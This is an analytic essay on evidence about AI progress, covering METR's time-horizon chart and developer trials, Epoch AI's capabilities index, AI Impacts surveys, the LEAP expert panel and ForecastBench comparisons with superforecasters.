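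Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. The gap between them was only ten points on the previous version, so the new one separates models better. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The human standard for these scores is not 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted.

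### The trial with experienced developers

A benchmark cannot show how much time a tool saves its user. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

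METR collected predictions from economists, machine learning researchers and the developers themselves.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, prediction | 39% less |
| Machine learning researchers, prediction | 38% less |
| The developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Every group had wrongly forecast a speed-up. METR, which calls the result surprising on its website, gave an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% more time, so a small slowdown was possible but a large speed-up was not. METR suggests that the surprise came partly from the best models of the time being able to solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Its later study of maintainers made the slowdown slightly easier to understand, because developers may still have to rewrite a change that passes its tests.

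Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had in fact slowed them down. This is the trial's most useful result for judging other evidence, because it means that even experts' impressions of their own speed are poor evidence. The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, since these developers knew their code so well that they had unusually little to gain from help.

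METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026 (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. However, some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, that its estimates were likely too low, and that it needed a different experimental design.

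METR has since tried other kinds of evidence. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 records of METR colleagues' sessions with a coding agent to find an upper limit on how much time the agent could have saved them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is best known for a chart of time horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study it closely and that AI companies compete over their places on it. The calculation, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains for general readers, starts with people. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, with task length on one axis and the model's chance of success on the other. The curve falls as tasks get longer:

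chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

Here k sets how steeply the curve falls. When a task is as long as the horizon, the fraction is 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also uses the curve to find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope k of about 0.58. The same curve gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The curve is so flat that a small change in the required reliability changes the horizon a lot.

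The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, though people often read it as how long a model can work. The two times differ widely on MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks models to rebuild whole programs without seeing their code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program in 14 hours, a job that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

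| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These estimates come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled every 212 days on average, which is a little more than threefold a year.

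### Objections to the time horizon

The chart has had too few long tasks to measure current models well. METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimate ranges from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that "extremely noisy" was no exaggeration. METR has responded to this criticism by adding longer tasks.

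The November figures suggest that the warning was justified. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February, 27 hours in November would mean it doubled about every eight months. METR's trend is a doubling every 3.6 months, and counting back from 27 hours at that rate gives about four and a half hours for February. That is just below the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, so the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high for the scale METR now uses.

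Each new set of tasks also changes the scale. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which removed faulty tasks and added longer ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a trend that doubled every six months before would now appear to double every five. With only seven models the size of the effect is uncertain, but part of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 came from the change of tasks. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

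Most critics focus on the kind of task. Lee complains, as others have about RE-Bench, that the tasks are better defined and easier to check than most real work. Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies shows how much this difference matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help.

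| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly two hours in October, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates the time its own staff, who know the code, would need. The type of work also matters, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Even so, a gap this large supports Naam's view that the METR chart is a poor guide to how long a task one can give an AI at work.

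Naam's further claim, that the gap is growing, is less well supported because it relies on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's success rates on both groups of longer tasks at least doubled in seven months.

METR accepted much of this criticism and began to include tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. METR believes models are improving on these tasks too, though from a lower level.

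The time horizon also doesn't account for cost. METR has therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best was cheaper than people only for small improvements.

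### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI tried to avoid dependence on a single set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0% to 100%. A computer finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best fit all the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

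The method also explains why benchmarks become too easy so fast. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, if a model scores 50% now on a benchmark with a slope of 3, its successor would score 84% a year later and 96% a year after that.

Epoch AI then checked its scale against METR's horizons. It fitted a line to 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, the most widely quoted coding score, predicted METR's measure of coding ability less accurately than guessing the average. Epoch AI's researchers admit that their main assumption, that one number can represent everything a model can do, is false. For example, Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted and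 lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points, so the index doesn't show which model was better. It is more informative over longer periods. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release, and no later model has kept the lead for much more than three months.

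### Forecasters who changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, base much of their forecasting on the time horizon. They extrapolate it to estimate when an AI could do all of a leading company's coding. Their dates have moved both later and earlier. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028, and by the end of that year it was about 2030. In spring 2026, partly because of METR's newer results, Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

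Ajeya Cotra's best-known revisions came before METR's chart existed. In 2020 her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 later changed her near-term expectations, leading her to raise her forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* notes that her original predictions were only a month old. By late November public models had reached 27 hours, much closer to her original forecast. The new task set makes the comparison imperfect, and companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, she revised her forecast because of one estimate with a very wide range, and the revision made it less accurate.

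A different kind of evidence changed more people's views in November. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where it saw data on training and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own combined index of benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In informal polls, staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, which is consistent with the results of its own trial with developers.

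Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly, because he had expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

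Readers have to take much of the report on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The 1.9 figure comes from benchmarks with checkable answers, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement. It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

### The audit of August 2026

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the evidence for such forecasts. The audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026. Forecasters often relate a model's ability to the computing power used to train it, but only seven of the 62 models have both a public estimate of that computing power and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models mostly keep their training computing power secret, and none of the 35 open-weight models in the sample has a METR time horizon. The missing data is a serious problem for forecasts that depend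 on computing power, but not for those that simply extend the horizon over time, as most of those above do.

Those forecasts are also affected by Costa's finding that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, testers and methods, so an error in any of these would affect all 52. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible, but wants other organisations to run similar measurements over the same period. The 62 models are a selection, so the percentage describes only this record.

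Forecasters who moved their dates after the chart and again after the report on Anthropic relied on the same organisation twice, and both times on tasks with checkable answers. When they apply the odds rule, they should not multiply the two likelihood ratios as if the results were independent. The trial with developers has less of this problem because it measured how long people took to do their own work, but it is also the measurement METR has found hardest to repeat.

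## Surveys that ask the same experts again

The forecasters who changed their dates after METR's results were a handful of people who publish their reasoning. To find out how much the views of a whole profession change, researchers have asked large groups the same questions at intervals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites a new group of machine-learning researchers each time, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people repeatedly.

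### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts emails its survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It drew them from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal from 2023 on. It mainly asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks the same about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

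| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come mainly from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts released the latest results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the numbers. The respondents made their 2042 forecast before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

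AI Impacts calculates a date by asking each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging need judgement calls. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning made it 2060. A difference of a year or two between surveys therefore means little.

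The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The median forecast for this task was 2023 in the 2016 survey and 2025 in the 2022 survey, which researchers answered a few months before ChatGPT came out. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counts the task as achieved in 2023, so the 2016 forecast was right and the 2022 forecast was two years too late.

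The other tasks show the same pattern. By Alexander's count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the 2016 group expected and was late on another six. It reached nine earlier than the 2022 group expected and was late on none. ChatGPT met five of those nine within about three months of the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The 2022 group also predicted that a program would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten a former champion in 2019. AI Impacts had kept the question so that the list would match the earlier one. Some respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood it, but that wouldn't explain the forecasts for the five tasks that no program had yet achieved.

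Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years from the present. A researcher who thinks a problem is hard but solvable might say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If so, predicted dates would move a year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates for single tasks moved later by a median of three years, half the six years expected under this theory. Answers to the main question do not fit the theory, because the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

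The researchers' forecasts were furthest off on the hardest tasks. In 2023 they thought AI would have a 50% chance in 27 years of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human input. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came three years after that forecast. If its model worked as independently as the question requires, the forecast was more than 20 years too late.

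### Did the new models cause the shift?

Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released their first chatbots. The main date had moved by one year in the previous six years, but it moved by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months between these two surveys. The new models are the obvious explanation, and Grace and colleagues found evidence against two others. They invited authors from more venues in 2023, but those from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. A statistical test on respondents asked to name a year for a given probability showed that the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

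This is still not proof, partly because each survey went mostly to new people. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the date may have moved partly because people who expect fast progress had entered the field. In 2023, two widely signed open letters also warned about AI, newspapers wrote about it constantly, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher who had never tested GPT-4 might have brought a date forward because colleagues were doing so. Nobody in the field missed the news, so no comparison group can separate the effect of the models from the effect of the publicity.

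The expected dates for single tasks moved by only one year on average, with 21 of 32 moving earlier and 11 later. The researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so most of these dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. The small shift is therefore weak evidence against an effect of the models, even though single tasks are where the models had visibly improved.

In 2023, researchers expected powerful AI sooner than before, but their views about its danger hardly changed. The median probability they gave to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% in both years, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Portfolio reports that the median had risen to 10% by the end of 2024.

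Low response rates can bias a survey, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the bias is probably small. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. She found that women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one researcher in ten was a woman. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than others did. A sample with a proportionate number of them might have given a slightly earlier date. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, which makes the five-year move between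 2023 and 2024 harder to interpret than the 13-year move before it.

### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, AI Impacts obtained very different answers to what is nearly the same question.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| The year by which machines could do every task, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17 |
| The chance that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years | 34 |
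| Every task, both versions combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 93 |

Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of being able to do a task by 2040 should give consistent answers whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. But people who estimated probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a date twice as far away. Alexander found a small example in the 2016 survey. When researchers had to name the year with a 50% chance that AI could sort images of unfamiliar objects, they said 2020, but when they had to give the chance that it could do so by 2026, they said 50%. They may have used 50% to mean "I don't know".

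The gap between tasks and occupations is stranger, because occupations are made of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations has been later in every survey, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in the paper's preprint that some people may have answered when firms would adopt the machines, although the question asks only when it would be possible. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes to the gap.

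The 2023 answers also conflict with one another, and differences in wording don't explain the conflict well. As a group, respondents expected machines that can do every task by 2047, but expected machines to solve a famous open problem, which is one such task, only by 2050. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so each person might have been consistent. Still, the conflict suggests that many had no worked-out view of when human-level AI would arrive and came up with a number when asked. Respondents also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, which is earlier than either date.

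These wording effects are a good reason to distrust any single date, but a weaker reason to distrust a change between surveys. AI Impacts asked both versions of the question about tasks every time and gave them equal weight, so the wording should affect the results similarly each year. In 2023 even the version with the later answers gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from the two versions combined in 2022.

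### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP avoids the main weakness of the AI Impacts surveys because it can compare each person's answers over time. It began in the summer of 2025 with experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes the aim as mapping the full range of views, and the experts disagreed widely. Their median chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter no more than 30%. The Navier–Stokes result arrived about a year later. It was 2.7 times as probable on an 81% forecast as on a 30% one, which is a moderate reason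 to trust the more confident experts' judgement of AI in mathematics.

The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. A 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and a 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

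| Group | Mean rating, summer 2025 | Mean rating, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts' ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a point in nine months, while new models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, kept breaking records. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of the large changes in both directions are probably noise, since people do not give exactly the same answer twice to a vague question. The averages rose because slightly more people moved up than down.

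"Within one point" is less stable than it sounds, though, because one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, and almost all of the plausible answers lie between 7 and 9. The level that each person thought most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

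Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, four months of organised argument had not brought the two groups closer together on the risk of extinction. Nine months of news may have narrowed the gap more than argument did, although this question was also easier to agree on. A small change in rating doesn't necessarily mean that a panellist failed to learn, since those who had expected rapid progress had no reason to raise their rating. The scale also measures AI's effect on society, which depends on laws, prices and habits as well as on what models can do.

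In the eighth wave, panellists predicted the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result exceeded the public's forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of December.

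The panellists seem to have extended the long-run trend. Their forecasts go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every 216 days. METR's better-known 50% horizon doubled every 212 days on average between 2019 and 2025. Extending the trend is usually sensible, but this method lags behind when growth speeds up. METR's November results use new tasks and a different success rate in the headline figure, so they don't show directly how far the forecast will miss.

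The eighth wave also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined to cover only mainly non-physical work. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The AI Impacts respondents gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. LEAP surveyed different people 16 months later, but the wording could again explain some of the difference, because LEAP's experts had to predict when their colleagues would be convinced, which could take years after AGI exists.

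Questions that ask experts to predict a panel's answers are easy to misreport. In the first wave, the Institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert said 23% would choose rapid progress. The Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed its wording after readers objected. The two differ because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

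Later waves have covered new subjects. The ninth covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The tenth covered health, life expectancy and wealth (the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The panel's next repeat of the question about 2040 will be more informative than the last, because it will follow the autumn's mathematical results.

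### When the experts are the human baseline

In its fifth wave, LEAP asked when AI would overtake some of its own panellists. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models questions about future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

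A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. By then, models had passed the median member of the public.

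In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had in the 2022 tournament. On this question they gave the earliest date, and they were the group that best understood the skill that models had to match.

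Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the Institute's description of superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but it quoted the panellists' own reasons. Many who predicted an early date also wrote that a pass would not mean much. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, and the models now answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial prices, where a computer can look up long records. These panellists had expected a pass and discounted it before it happened, so they did not raise their standard after seeing the result.

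They also objected that the Institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one may come out ahead by luck. Suppose ten systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10% chance of scoring better than them. If these chances are independent, at least one system will score better about 65% of the time.

Much of the dispute is about which questions should count. ForecastBench uses a program to generate "dataset" questions from Wikipedia and from series of economic, financial and conflict data, such as whether a price will be higher on a given date. It takes "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and these often concern events with no close precedent. Good Judgment argued that market questions are closer to the work its forecasters do. In early 2026 superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on them than the nearest AI system.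 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in March they still led on dataset questions too. The company added that most of the questions resolved so far were short-term, and that the benchmark does not test teamwork, updating a forecast as news arrives or deciding which questions to ask.

Models caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

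The Institute was responding to a blog post by Alexander, but its findings are also relevant to Good Judgment's objection. It wrote that market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like judgement, and that models may have an advantage on dataset questions. Good Judgment's strongest evidence in the winter was the large human lead on market questions, which had disappeared by July. The company's other objections still stand, and the Institute itself warns that its comparison with people who last forecast in 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

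"Indistinguishable" is also a weaker result than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one the Institute found would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so those two may well be slightly worse than the superforecasters. The evidence is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many, although three of them came from one company and many probably answered the same questions. The panel forecast 2028 as the date when models would beat the superforecasters. A draw in July 2026 does not quite meet that forecast, but it does make the median expert's date of 2030 look late.

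A bot's rank in a forecasting tournament depends heavily on which entrants it is compared with, as GPT-4's rank on the bar exam did. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 37th of 551 entrants in the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2025, in the top 7%. But many entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 51 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, 37th place put the bot in the bottom third. In the autumn, a bot using the same model ranked 23rd of the 42 entrants who met that threshold, about average for committed amateurs.

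In July the Institute said it would hold a new round with superforecasters in the autumn of 2026. This would let it measure how well people do on the questions that models answer now, instead of estimating that from 2024 results.
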